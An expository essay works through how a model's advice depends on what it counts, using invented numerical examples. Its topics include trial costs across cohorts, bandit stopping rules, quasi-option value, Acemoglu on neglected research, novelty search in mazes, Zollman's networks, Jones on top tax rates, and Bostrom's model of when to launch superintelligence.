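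Suppose the ministry tries the alternative on 1 per cent of the people born in one year. The expected loss, averaged over everyone born that year, is 0.031 years, or about 11 days. The ministry drops the alternative if it fails, but if it succeeds, everyone born later can have five more years. Each later cohort therefore has an expected gain of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 years per person, about 16 times the loss. An option with a poor average can still be worth trying because later cohorts share only in its success. Even with a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected gain to one later cohort of the same size would exceed the expected loss from the trial, if that cohort counted in full.

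If the ministry counts only people born in the year of the trial, the trial is a pure loss. The time horizon must extend at least to the first cohort that can use the result, which could come 80 years later if the trial follows whole lifespans. Over such a long period, much depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. The table assumes that a successful alternative benefits 50 yearly cohorts before something better replaces it, and discounts each cohort's benefit according to its year of birth. Benefits are in years of life per person, so they can be compared with the loss of 0.031.

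| Discount rate | Expected benefit if results take 20 years | Expected benefit if results take 80 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 3% | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 3.6 | 0.19 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 0.014 |

With an 80-year wait, the trial stops being worthwhile at a discount rate of about 7 per cent, but with a 20-year wait it is easily worthwhile at every rate in the table. Early evidence, such as death rates in childhood, can therefore be worth more than a larger trial.

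The benefit also depends on whether the ministry can withdraw a failed alternative. Let q be the chance that a failure spreads to everyone anyway, perhaps because hospitals have already retrained staff or because the practice has become popular. The alternative has a 90 per cent chance of failing, and a failure that spreads means a loss of four years, so each later cohort's expected gain is 0.5 − 3.6q years. The gain disappears when q reaches about 14 per cent.

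A misleading result does similar damage. If the trial gives the right verdict with probability a, whether the true answer is favourable or unfavourable, the expected gain from following it is 0.5a − 3.6(1 − a). This is positive only if a is above 88 per cent. If a were 80 per cent, a ministry that followed the verdict would expect to lose, because failures are so common that most favourable verdicts would be wrong. A ministry that understood this would ignore the verdict and gain nothing from the trial, despite its cost.

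Chance alone would cause little error here. With 6,000 participants and a typical spread of 15 years in age at death, the average would be accurate to within about 0.4 years, easily enough to tell 76 from 85. Bias is a greater danger. For example, if healthier families were more likely to join, the alternative could look better than it was.

### Why a rational learner may give up too early

A ministry may also need to decide when to stop a trial. Statisticians and economists study this choice with the two-armed bandit, an imaginary slot machine with two levers that pay out at different rates. The player doesn't know both rates, and each pull gives information only about the lever she chose. She wants to win money now but also needs to learn which lever is better.

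Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied the problem to a shop that doesn't know how many customers will buy at different prices. He showed that if the shop discounts future profits, it may settle permanently on the worse price, even when it follows the best possible policy given what it knows.

A medical example with invented figures shows why. A standard treatment cures 60 per cent of patients. A new one cures either 75 or 25 per cent, each equally likely. Its expected cure rate is 50 per cent, so a doctor who thought only about the patient in front of her would never use it. Suppose instead that she gives each patient 90 per cent of the weight of the one before. The standard treatment is then worth a discounted total of 6 cures, while trying the new one and responding in the best way to the results is worth about 6.2, so she should try it.

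If her first patient recovers, the probability that the new treatment is the better one rises from 50 to 75 per cent. If he doesn't, it falls to 25 per cent, and her best policy is to return to the standard treatment, because the possible benefit of learning more no longer outweighs the likely harm. She already knows the standard treatment's cure rate, so its results will give her no reason to reconsider the new one.

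In general, she should give up on the new treatment once failures outnumber successes by some margin, k. If the treatment cures 75 per cent of patients, she will still reach that margin at some point with probability (0.25/0.75)ᵏ, or 1 in 3ᵏ.

| Weight of each patient relative to the one before | Margin at which she should give up | Chance of abandoning a better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
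| 0.99 | 3 | 1 in 27 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 1 in 243 |

Patience makes the mistake rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Nor is the doctor careless, since any more persistent policy would have a lower expected value by her own standard. But a health service treats far more patients than she does, and all of them could benefit from what she learns. If every doctor considers only her own patients, the health service will learn too little.

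### The value of keeping an option open

Abandoning a treatment does less harm if somebody can take it up again. Sometimes that is impossible because the last people who knew how to do something have died or a habitat has gone. Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed such irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry did so in the same year. Their work led to the idea of quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. This is a more precise form of option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

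Suppose a ministry is considering closing the last school that teaches an old surgical technique. Closing it now would save resources worth 1 unit this decade and 4 units in the next. The ministry couldn't reopen it later, because the teachers would have retired. There is a 30 per cent chance that the technique will turn out to be worth 10 units in the next decade, perhaps because a new infection makes modern surgery more dangerous. Otherwise it will be worth nothing.

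Closing the school now is worth 1 + 4 = 5. Keeping it whatever happens is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3. A ministry that compared only these two policies would close it. But it could also keep the school for a decade, find out whether the technique is needed, and then decide. Waiting is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, which makes it the best of the three policies.

If the ministry waited but learned nothing, its best choice would be to close the school in the next decade, for a value of 4. Learning raises this to 5.8, so the quasi-option value is 1.8. Investment analysts often use a different measure, named after Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that the Dixit-Pindyck measure captures the net value of preservation when learning is possible. Here it is 5.8 − 5 = 0.8, which is lower than the quasi-option value because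 it also subtracts the first decade's savings that the ministry gives up by waiting.

Waiting is worthwhile in this case if the technique has more than a one in six chance of being needed. If the ministry could not learn more by waiting, that chance would have to be above one in two to justify keeping the school. An analyst who ignores the option to wait can therefore greatly undervalue rare practices.

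This argument does not favour delay in every case. The OECD points out that a policy's benefits, as well as its costs, can be irreversible; patients who die while a ministry waits are an example. The argument also requires that somebody learns something in the meantime. If the only way to find out whether the old technique works against a new infection is to use it, keeping the school open and forbidding the operation would achieve very little. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the standard conclusions change when development is a matter of degree instead of all or nothing, so a ministry that can shrink the school needs a more detailed calculation than this one.

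### Why markets may neglect alternatives

Companies and researchers also run trials without instruction from a ministry. In *Diversity and Technological Progress*, Acemoglu (2012) asks whether they have enough reason to work on alternatives that nobody can sell yet. He gives the example of transport, where almost all research went into petrol vehicles until the first decade of this century, although people widely recognised that other kinds would later have a large market.

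A company that improves today's product can sell the improvement immediately. If it improves a product that customers will want only later, a rival will probably have overtaken it by then. Patents stop the rival from copying the invention, but if the rival's own improvement is big enough, it can build on the invention without paying the first company. Society benefits from both inventions, while the first inventor may earn nothing.

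In Acemoglu's simplest model, a scientist divides her time between a technology already in use and an alternative. She spends a share x on the current technology, and her chance of improving it is h(x), which has diminishing returns. Her chance of improving the alternative is h(1 − x). In the next period, the alternative replaces the current technology with probability p. With probability v, other people improve on her invention first and she earns nothing more from it. Writing h′ for the extra chance of success from a little more time, she divides her time so that

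h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x)p(1 − v).

A planner who cared about total output would also count the later improvements that build on her work. If each improvement multiplies quality by 1 + λ, the planner's condition is

h′(x)[1 + (1 − p)(1 − v) + (1 − p)v(1 + λ)] = h′(1 − x)[p(1 − v) + pv(1 + λ)].

To see the size of the gap, suppose h is proportional to the square root of the time spent, p is 50 per cent, and each improvement raises quality by 20 per cent.

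| Chance that others overtake her (v) | Time she spends on the alternative | Time a planner would choose |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.8% | 11.2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 12.3% |

The faster other people innovate, the less a researcher works on the alternative technology, while the planner would want her to work on it slightly more. In either case, she still spends most of her time on the current technology.

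Acemoglu's fuller model has many products and a continuous stream of inventions. Research on alternatives can disappear completely in this model, and he proves that moving a few scientists to such research would then raise long-run growth if products become obsolete often enough. This condition is demanding because he assumes that alternatives are easier to improve, but not by enough to outweigh their lower quality. Products must therefore become obsolete at least as often as someone makes a patentable improvement to them. In an industry where a technology improves every year and lasts for decades, the model supports concentrating research on that technology.

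Differences among researchers can make up for part of the shortfall. Some scientists are unusually good at neglected subjects, unusually optimistic about them, or more interested in them than in money. Acemoglu shows that a little more diversity of this kind can raise growth, but a large increase may not, because too many people could leave the current technology. A patent system that rewarded every contribution to later inventions would solve the problem, but he considers it impractical, since makers of lasers, for example, would have to pay royalties to Einstein.

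He also warns against using hindsight as evidence. Even several cases in which more varied research would have succeeded don't prove that it was the better choice at the time, because they leave out the alternatives that would have failed.

### Searching without aiming at the goal

In these models, people at least know what they are trying to improve. Inventors often don't know which intermediate steps will lead to the result they want, and choosing the steps that look closest to it can leave them at a dead end.

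The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tested this in 2011 with simulated robots in mazes. Each robot sensed nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and a small neural network controlled its movements. A program produced new networks by altering and combining earlier ones that had scored well. In one version, a robot scored better the closer it finished to the goal. In another, called novelty search, it scored better the farther it finished from where other robots had ended up, regardless of the goal. A third version selected robots at random. Lehman and Stanley ran each version 40 times on a medium maze and 40 times on a hard one. They also ran the first two versions 100 times on a copy of the hard maze without two of its outer walls.

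| Maze | Runs solved by aiming at the goal | Runs solved by novelty search | Runs solved by random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 attempts, compared with 56,334 for the goal-based version. The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, while the correct route first leads away from it. The goal-based program therefore scored robots in dead ends above those that had started along the correct route, and kept breeding from the wrong ones. Novelty search also filled the dead ends, but then had to search elsewhere.

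Removing the two walls almost eliminated the advantage. Robots could then wander into empty space, where they could always find a new place to stop without learning anything about mazes. The definition of novelty also mattered. When Lehman and Stanley treated robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Rewarding difference works best when the differences are relevant to the problem and the environment limits the number of irrelevant ones.

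Later programs, called quality-diversity algorithms, combine novelty with performance. They sort solutions into kinds and keep the best found so far of each. A new solution competes only with others of its kind, so a promising but unfinished idea doesn't have to beat the overall leader. In a health service, this would mean looking for the best small rural clinic and the best large city hospital separately, instead of closing whichever scored lower. But somebody still has to decide which kinds to keep. Researchers have also solved deceptive problems of this type without rewarding novelty, by splitting the objective into parts and favouring solutions that do well on different parts.

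The maze results prove that pursuing a goal directly can be a bad way to reach it, but they don't establish how often this happens outside mazes that researchers designed to be deceptive. Failed attempts also had almost no consequences. In the hard maze, successful novelty searches needed an average of 35,109 attempts, and no society could try that many ways of running hospitals.

### How much should experimenters know about each other?

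People who share their results can avoid repeating each other's failures, but they may also all copy the first reasonable solution and so test fewer alternatives.

Derex and Boyd (2016) tested this with people in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. Working in groups of six, 144 students looked for a cure for an imaginary virus by combining six ingredients, as Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* describes. The best cures depended on two separate intermediate discoveries. In some groups, all six members could see each other's solutions throughout. In the others, the members worked in three pairs that exchanged members twice, according to *Collective minds*.

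ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that 58 per cent of members of partly connected groups found the most complex cures, while no member of a fully connected group did. The separate pairs within the partly connected groups produced more diverse solutions, and members who moved between pairs could combine them.

The difference is large, but members of a group influence each other, so the experiment is closer to 24 observations than to 144. The task also favoured separation, because success required two different lines of discovery. A problem with a single line of improvement might reward groups that copy quickly.

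Total isolation would not have helped either, because nobody could then have combined the two discoveries. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review of research on animals, humans and machines, reports modelling in which an intermediate level of connection can be best. It also describes the BaYaka, hunter-gatherers who use 32 medicinal plants between them, although no single person in the study knew all of them. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) likewise found in a model that intermediate levels of fragmentation produce the most cultural accumulation. But the right level isn't obvious in practice, and *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* says it is unclear how a network's structure affects the pace of cultural accumulation.

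The same question arises in science. In *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, Zollman (2007) simulated a community of scientists who face a bandit problem. Each scientist uses whichever option looks better and learns from her own results and those of connected colleagues. Zollman found that, in some contexts, the community is more reliable but slower to reach agreement when its members know less about each other's results.

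In a hypothetical trial, ten doctors each test a new treatment on 100 patients. The old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and the new one cures 51 per cent, but the doctors don't know this. They give up the new treatment if their results show that it cured fewer than half. If they pool their 1,000 results, there is a 25 per cent chance that all ten give up. If they work separately, about four will probably give up, but the chance that all ten do is less than one in ten thousand. The others go on collecting evidence that could later persuade the rest. Meanwhile, patients of the doctors who gave up get the worse treatment.

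Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied to Zollman in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They varied the model's parameters and found that the benefit of reduced communication was not robust. According to *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), they concluded that the benefit arises only for hard problems, where scientists struggle to tell which option is better. The example of the ten doctors also shows this. If the new treatment cured 55 per cent of patients, the chance that the pooled results would mislead the doctors would fall from 25 per cent to less than one in a thousand, so they would have almost nothing to gain from secrecy.

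In a 2016 preprint of the paper, the three went further and called reducing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation", a phrase missing from the published abstract. This is a strong objection to hiding results, but a weaker one to keeping variety in what people try. Doctors can publish everything they find and still agree that some of them will keep testing an unpopular treatment. The harm in the doctors' case came from all ten acting on the same evidence in the same way, and hiding results is only one way to prevent that.

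### Who bears the cost of failed trials?

All these arguments are about what later people learn, but the people in a failed trial may get nothing from it. In the lifespan example, the loss of 11 days per person is an average over a whole cohort, but 99 per cent of that cohort lose nothing. The participants have a 90 per cent chance of losing four years each. With 6,000 participants, a failure would mean 24,000 years of life lost.

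Each participant in the trial loses an expected 3.1 years, while the first cohort to use the result gains an expected 50 years for every participant. But nobody can give those years to a participant who has died. Johanna Thoma's concern about concentrated risk, which she raised against simple totals, applies with more force here because the ministry would know in advance that most trials like this one fail.

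Mill's condition that people experiment at their own risk covers only some cases. An adult who joins a commune or tries an unusual diet can choose the risk and usually change her mind, but the newborns in the lifespan trial can do neither. Parents who choose an experimental school take a risk largely on their children's behalf, and patients in a hospital with an unusual protocol may not know there is an alternative. Most experiments with institutions are like these, so Mill's argument can't justify them without a further argument about consent.

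Being able to stop early helps considerably. Suppose the participants can return to standard practice at the first signs of failure, having lost x years instead of four. Their own expected gain is then 0.1 × 5 − 0.9x years, which is positive if x is below about 0.56. A trial that ends within that limit is worth joining even for someone who cares nothing for later generations. If failure shows up only after decades, participants can't limit their losses this way, and a ministry would have to rely on volunteers willing to accept a likely loss for other people's benefit.

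Refusing every trial also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. If the alternative is the better practice, everyone living under the standard one dies five years sooner than necessary. Unlike the participants in a failed trial, they can't identify what harmed them or demand compensation.

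## How much does a model's advice depend on what it counts?

When an analyst adds a missing loss to a model, the recommended policy may hardly change, or it may reverse. Economists who study the top rate of income tax usually ask how much revenue a rate would raise and leave out its effect on innovation. Jones (2022), in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas*, calculated the best rate with and without that effect. In his baseline, the best rate is 91 per cent for a government that ignores innovation and wants the most revenue, but 9 per cent for one that takes innovation into account and wants to make workers as well off as possible.

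### The standard formula

The top tax rate applies only to income above a threshold. If a government raises this rate, it collects more from each dollar above the threshold, but top earners may work less and earn fewer of those dollars. Revenue is highest at the rate where the two effects balance.

Let z be the average income of a top earner, z₀ the threshold and τ the top rate. Above the threshold, she pays τ(z − z₀) in tax. If the rate rises by a small amount dτ and she changes nothing, she pays (z − z₀)dτ more. But she also keeps a smaller share of each extra dollar, 1 − τ. Let ζ be the percentage by which her income rises when that share rises by 1 per cent. Her income then falls by ζz·dτ/(1 − τ), and the government loses a fraction τ of this. The gain equals the loss when

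z − z₀ = τζz/(1 − τ).

Writing a for z/(z − z₀), this becomes

τ = 1/(1 + aζ).

This formula comes from the economists Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez. With a = 1.5 and ζ = 0.2, it gives a top rate of 77 per cent.

Revenue is a proxy here for the welfare of everyone below the threshold, because raising more from top earners allows lower taxes or better services for everyone else. The proxy works as long as top earners' decisions don't affect other people's pay.

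### Adding the effect of ideas

Jones argues that these decisions do affect other people's pay, because some top earners create new products and ways of working. *How to set top tax rates without deterring innovation*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow, quotes his comparison of ideas with computers: a billion workers need a billion computers, but one new idea can serve them all at once.

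His model divides top earners into managers and entrepreneurs. With everything else held constant, the economy's long-run output Y is proportional to

(entrepreneurs' effort)^γ × (managers' effort)^φ.

Managers' effort has a limited influence on output because its exponent, φ, is one of several, including the one for ordinary labour, that must add up to one. Jones sets φ at 0.15. The exponent for ideas, γ, has no such limit, and his baseline value is 0.5. If both groups respond to taxes with the same strength, ζ, output rises by η = (γ + φ)ζ per cent when top earners keep 1 per cent more of each extra dollar. In the baseline, ζ is 0.2, so η is 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.13. Leaving out ideas sets γ to zero and reduces η to 0.03.

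Suppose that top earners receive 15 per cent of all income, that 10 per cent of all income is above the threshold, and that the tax rate below it is 20 per cent. Raising the top rate by dτ brings in 0.10Y·dτ if nobody reacts. But output falls by ηY·dτ/(1 − τ). Of each dollar of lost output, 85 cents would have gone to other people, who pay 20 per cent tax, and 15 cents to top earners, who pay τ. The gain and the loss are equal when

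0.10(1 − τ) = η(0.85 × 0.20 + 0.15τ),

which gives

τ = (0.10 − 0.17η)/(0.10 + 0.15η).

The rate is 91 per cent when the model leaves out ideas and 65 per cent when it includes them. The first figure is higher than Diamond and Saez's 77 per cent because when managers work less, their effort becomes scarcer and earns more per unit, so their taxable income falls less.

A government that maximises revenue still counts only the tax it loses when workers' pay falls. If slower innovation costs a worker $100, the government loses $20 and she loses the other $80. In a second set of calculations, Jones therefore maximises workers' after-tax income. The government must raise 20 per cent of output, and any extra revenue from top earners lowers the tax rate for everyone else.

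| Goal | Ideas left out | Ideas included |
|---|---|---|
| Most revenue | 91% | 65% |
| Highest welfare for workers | 76% | 9% |

Including ideas alone lowers the rate by 26 percentage points, and changing the goal alone lowers it by 15. Making both changes lowers it by 82, twice the sum of the separate effects. Most of the harm from slower innovation is to workers' take-home pay, so that harm has its full effect on the rate only in a model that includes both the harm and the pay.

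For example, cutting the top rate from 75 to 50 per cent doubles what top earners keep of each extra dollar, from 25 to 50 cents. With ζ at 0.2, entrepreneurs' effort rises by a factor of 2^0.2, or about 15 per cent. With γ at 0.5, that extra effort raises long-run output by about 7 per cent. The cut costs the government 2.5 per cent of output before anyone reacts. If the other 90 per cent of earners make up the lost revenue, they lose about 2.8 per cent of their income, which is less than they gain from the higher output.

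### How firm is the 9 per cent?

Jones reports a range from −26 to 50 per cent around the 9 per cent, where a negative rate is a subsidy. To get this range, he varies only ζ, the strength of top earners' response. He is also unsure about γ, the importance of ideas, and varying both gives a much wider range of rates:

| Importance of ideas (γ) | Weak response (ζ = 0.1) | Baseline response (ζ = 0.2) | Strong response (ζ = 0.3) |
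|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 76% | 64% |
| 1/8 | 78% | 57% | 38% |
| 1/4 | 68% | 40% | 15% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 9% | −26% |
| 1 | 18% | −43% | −90% |

Jones bases his values for γ on a rough comparison. In his model, income per person grows in the long run at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of the number of researchers, and this multiple is the overall importance of ideas. Incomes grow at 1 to 2 per cent a year and the number of researchers at 1 to 4 per cent, so the multiple lies between a quarter and two. But the multiple covers both basic science and its applications, while top taxes in the model discourage only the applied work. Jones says it is "far from obvious" how to separate the two, and tries values for γ from one-eighth to one.

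He argues that future estimates of the best top tax rate should include innovation. He warns that he isn't aiming to estimate that rate himself, because his model omits too much. SIEPR reports that he concludes the optimal rate should be "anywhere from 50 percent to 9 percent, or even lower", and explains only in the next paragraph that calculating this rate wasn't his main aim, so readers could easily miss the warning.

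Even so, every positive value of γ in the table gives a lower top tax rate than zero does. If top taxes discourage innovation at all, leaving ideas out of the model makes its recommended rate too high.

### Do inventors respond to taxes?

According to Jones's summary, a 2019 study by Alex Bell and co-authors, which combined tax records with patent data, suggests that top tax rates may have only a small effect, at least on who becomes an inventor. Inventors' earnings are so uneven that choosing the career is like buying a lottery ticket. A tax on the highest earnings takes money from people who are already rich and value an extra dollar less, so it does little to deter a cautious person from becoming an inventor.

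Partly for this reason, Jones leaves career choice out of his model. The number of entrepreneurs is fixed, and taxes affect only how hard they work. Bell's finding is therefore compatible with Jones's assumptions but doesn't support them.

Uneven rewards can also suggest that entrepreneurs respond strongly to taxes. In US data on venture capital from 1987 to 2008, Robert Hall and Susan Woodward found that nearly three-quarters of entrepreneurs received nothing when their investors sold out, while a few received more than a billion dollars. For a fairly cautious entrepreneur, such a gamble is worth only slightly more than nothing. Jones infers that the tax on success could strongly affect whether people start companies. The two arguments differ partly over how many people are nearly indifferent about starting one, since a small change in the gamble's value can change only those people's decisions.

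The best evidence on effort, in Jones's view, comes from a 2022 study of US inventors by Ufuk Akcigit and co-authors. SIEPR quotes its most striking result, that innovation rose by more than 20 per cent when inventors could keep 10 per cent more of their income. Jones explains that this figure includes inventors who moved between states, and those moves aren't a gain for the country. The study's figures for individuals are smaller. For the most productive tenth of inventors, ζ is about 0.8 or 0.9. For the rest, who will probably never pay the top rate, it is 0.18 or lower. The overall figure is 0.3 if researchers count patents and 0.15 if they count citations, consistent with Jones's range of 0.1 to 0.3.

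His formula also shows how much this evidence matters. If entrepreneurs didn't respond at all and managers responded as in the baseline, the rate that is best for workers would be 76 per cent, the same as if ideas didn't exist. If entrepreneurs responded a quarter as strongly as he assumes, it would be 57 per cent.

The historical evidence is inconclusive. The top US income tax rate was above 90 per cent for much of the 1950s and early 1960s, when the economy grew unusually fast, and growth slowed in the decades when the rate came down. Jones treats this as a serious challenge to any theory of growth. He replies that the government was also investing heavily in basic research after the Second World War, and that growth might have slowed even more without the tax cuts. Nobody can observe how the economy would have grown without those cuts, so he defends the theory without adding evidence for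 it.

He also names several omitted factors that could raise the best rate. High top taxes might persuade talented people to start companies instead of managing hedge funds. If some top incomes come from capturing other people's wealth, discouraging the effort behind them does less harm. A strong safety net or lenient bankruptcy law might encourage people to take risks even without large rewards for success.

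### Relying on other countries' ideas

Jones assumes a closed economy, in which a country uses only its own ideas. If a country gets most of its ideas from abroad, its own taxes will reduce its supply of ideas much less.

Suppose there are ten identical countries, each producing a tenth of the ideas that all of them use. A country that raises its top rate discourages only its own innovators, who produce a tenth of the ideas it uses. This reduces η from 0.13 to 0.04, and the rate that is best for its workers rises from 9 to about 68 per cent. But if all ten countries choose that higher rate, innovation falls everywhere. Long-run output is about 13 per cent lower than if they had all chosen 9 per cent, and workers in every country are worse off.

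Each country's calculation is correct for its own workers but leaves out workers in the other nine. Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier model a related possibility, in which "cuddly" societies that protect their people rely on innovations made in "cutthroat" ones. Whether real welfare states rely on others in this way depends on whether protection reduces innovation, and there is reason to doubt that it does, because safety nets may also help people innovate.

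### Medicines that nobody develops

Drug price controls raise a similar problem. Lower prices help patients and health services immediately, but they reduce the reward for developing new medicines. The UK government gave some weight to this in April 2026, when it raised the price that NICE will accept for a QALY.

An example with invented figures shows why estimates of the loss could differ widely. A price cap saves a health service enough to provide an extra 10,000 QALYs a year through other care. It also reduces drug companies' expected revenue by 5 per cent. Without the cap, the companies would develop 30 new medicines a year. The table gives the QALYs lost for each year the cap is in force.

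| Effect on new medicines | Each lost medicine is worth 4,000 QALYs | Each lost medicine is worth 20,000 QALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% fewer (0.3 a year) | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| 5% fewer (1.5 a year) | 6,000 | 30,000 |

The cap does more good than harm in every case except the last, where it does three times as much harm as good. Two analysts who disagree by a factor of five about each assumption can therefore disagree by a factor of 25 about the loss.

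The value of the medicines lost depends on which projects companies cancel, so counting them isn't enough. If companies cancel the least promising projects first, using the average value of existing medicines overstates the loss. If they cancel the most expensive and uncertain ones, it could understate the loss, since these may include the major advances.

A model's advice also depends on how many years it covers. If a medicine takes twelve years to develop and the cap affects only new projects, a ten-year forecast includes 100,000 QALYs of benefit and none of the loss.

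### Risking everything for longer lives

In these examples, a model that ignores innovation makes the safe or generous policy look too good. A model can also favour innovation too strongly if it leaves out some of the people who would bear the risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people should launch superintelligence, roughly, AI far more capable than any human. He thinks it could cure diseases and reverse ageing but might also kill everyone.

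His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. People now alive have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, they have an average of 1,400. If x is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

So x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. At a risk of 96 per cent, life expectancy would rise from 40 to 56 years, although everyone would almost certainly die immediately.

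Bostrom gets the 40 years of remaining life by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result. The 1,400 years is roughly how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy adult in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year (1/0.0007 is roughly 1,400). Neither figure needs to be exact, since the limit would still be 96 per cent with 50 years instead of 40. But if superintelligence extended remaining life only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

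Other choices about what to count also matter. Bostrom tries discounting future years by 3 per cent a year, making life after a successful launch twice as good, and valuing each extra year less the more years a person already has. The table adds these changes one at a time. The last column allows the launch to be delayed, assuming the risk is 50 per cent now and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year.

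| What the model counts | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Also discounts later years | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Also makes later life twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Also gives extra years diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years |

Changing what the model counts shifts the acceptable risk far more than the best delay. A model that looks unreliable for deciding whether to launch can therefore be more reliable for deciding when, at least under these assumptions.

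Even the last row describes someone willing to take large risks. If we ignore discounting, she would accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death to double her remaining life. Bostrom remarks that few people would accept a 50 per cent chance of death for the same gain.

### When waiting is worthwhile

The timing model balances two causes of death. Launching too early makes a catastrophe more likely than it needed to be, but launching late means that people who could have had very long lives die of ordinary causes while they wait.

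Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p the initial risk of catastrophe and r the rate at which safety research reduces it. If the launch takes place at time t, the average number of remaining years is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − pe^(−rt))/m₁.

The first term covers life before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it succeeds and the years that follow. This total is highest when the risk has fallen to

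(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk is already below this level, people should launch immediately. The level doesn't depend on the initial risk, which affects only how long it takes to get there. For an initial risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

| Reduction in risk each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
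| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Very slow progress favours launching at once because waiting achieves little. The first year of waiting would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, while about 2.5 per cent of people would die. If progress is very fast, the work is soon done, which favours a short delay.

The best delay also depends on how long people would live anyway, so it differs from person to person. If ordinary medicine cut the death rate to a tenth of its present level, the best delay in the 10 per cent case would increase from 9 to 32 years. Someone with five years left should prefer an immediate launch, even at a 50 per cent risk, while someone with 60 years left should prefer to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay, since people who are old, sick or poor tend to have less to lose.

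In his more detailed models, safety research speeds up once researchers have a system they can study directly. The best policy in these models is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use. He also models safety tests whose results determine whether to launch or keep waiting. As with the school that taught an old surgical technique, waiting is worth more when it provides information that can change the decision.

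### The people the model leaves out

Bostrom considers only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, including the moral status of digital minds. For most of the paper, he assumes that someone can choose a launch date, though real attempts to delay AI could fail or backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries. For such reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

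A small change to the simple rule shows how much the first omission matters. Suppose that future generations will live a total of f years for each person now alive, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, unless a catastrophe kills everyone first. Launching then increases total years of life if

(1 − x)(1,400 + f) > 40 + f,

so x must be below 1,360/(1,400 + f). If the population stays about the same size, each further year of human history adds roughly one year to f.

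| Future years of life per person now alive | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% |

This version assumes that success does nothing for future generations. If superintelligence protected humanity from other disasters, as Bostrom thinks it might, the acceptable risk would be higher. For example, if f were 10,000 without superintelligence and 20,000 with it, the limit would rise from 12 to 53 per cent. The calculation also gives a year in the life of someone not yet born the same value as a year in the life of someone alive, which many people would reject. But the 97 per cent figure depends on giving the unborn person's year a value of zero, which is just as much a moral judgement.

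The rule also ignores how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk in his models could stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A 90 per cent chance that everyone dies therefore counts the same as the certain death of 90 per cent of people. Anyone who cares about humanity's survival has a reason to treat these differently, because survivors could have descendants. When a reader raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that the simple rule shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable.

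In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this kind of disclaimer inadequate. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the calculation for living people first, at a time when AI companies might use it to justify haste. He also argues that the model counts people's wellbeing but mostly leaves out what they want. Bostrom does discuss care for relatives and friends, and suggests that its effects roughly cancel out, since grandparents might accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake and grandchildren might accept an earlier launch for their grandparents' sake. Haggstrom answers that his own concern for future generations is left out of that calculation.

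He expects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. This is a guess, but 1 per cent is far below 97 per cent. In the extended rule, f would have to be about 135,000 to lower the limit to 1 per cent.

In the discussion published with an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only living people is correct, or the view he would endorse after considering everything. He defended studying it separately because it could be one part of a more plausible view. He also accepted that people might quote his conclusions without the qualifications. His defence is reasonable for a study of one moral view, but a government using the results would still have to decide how much weight to give that view.

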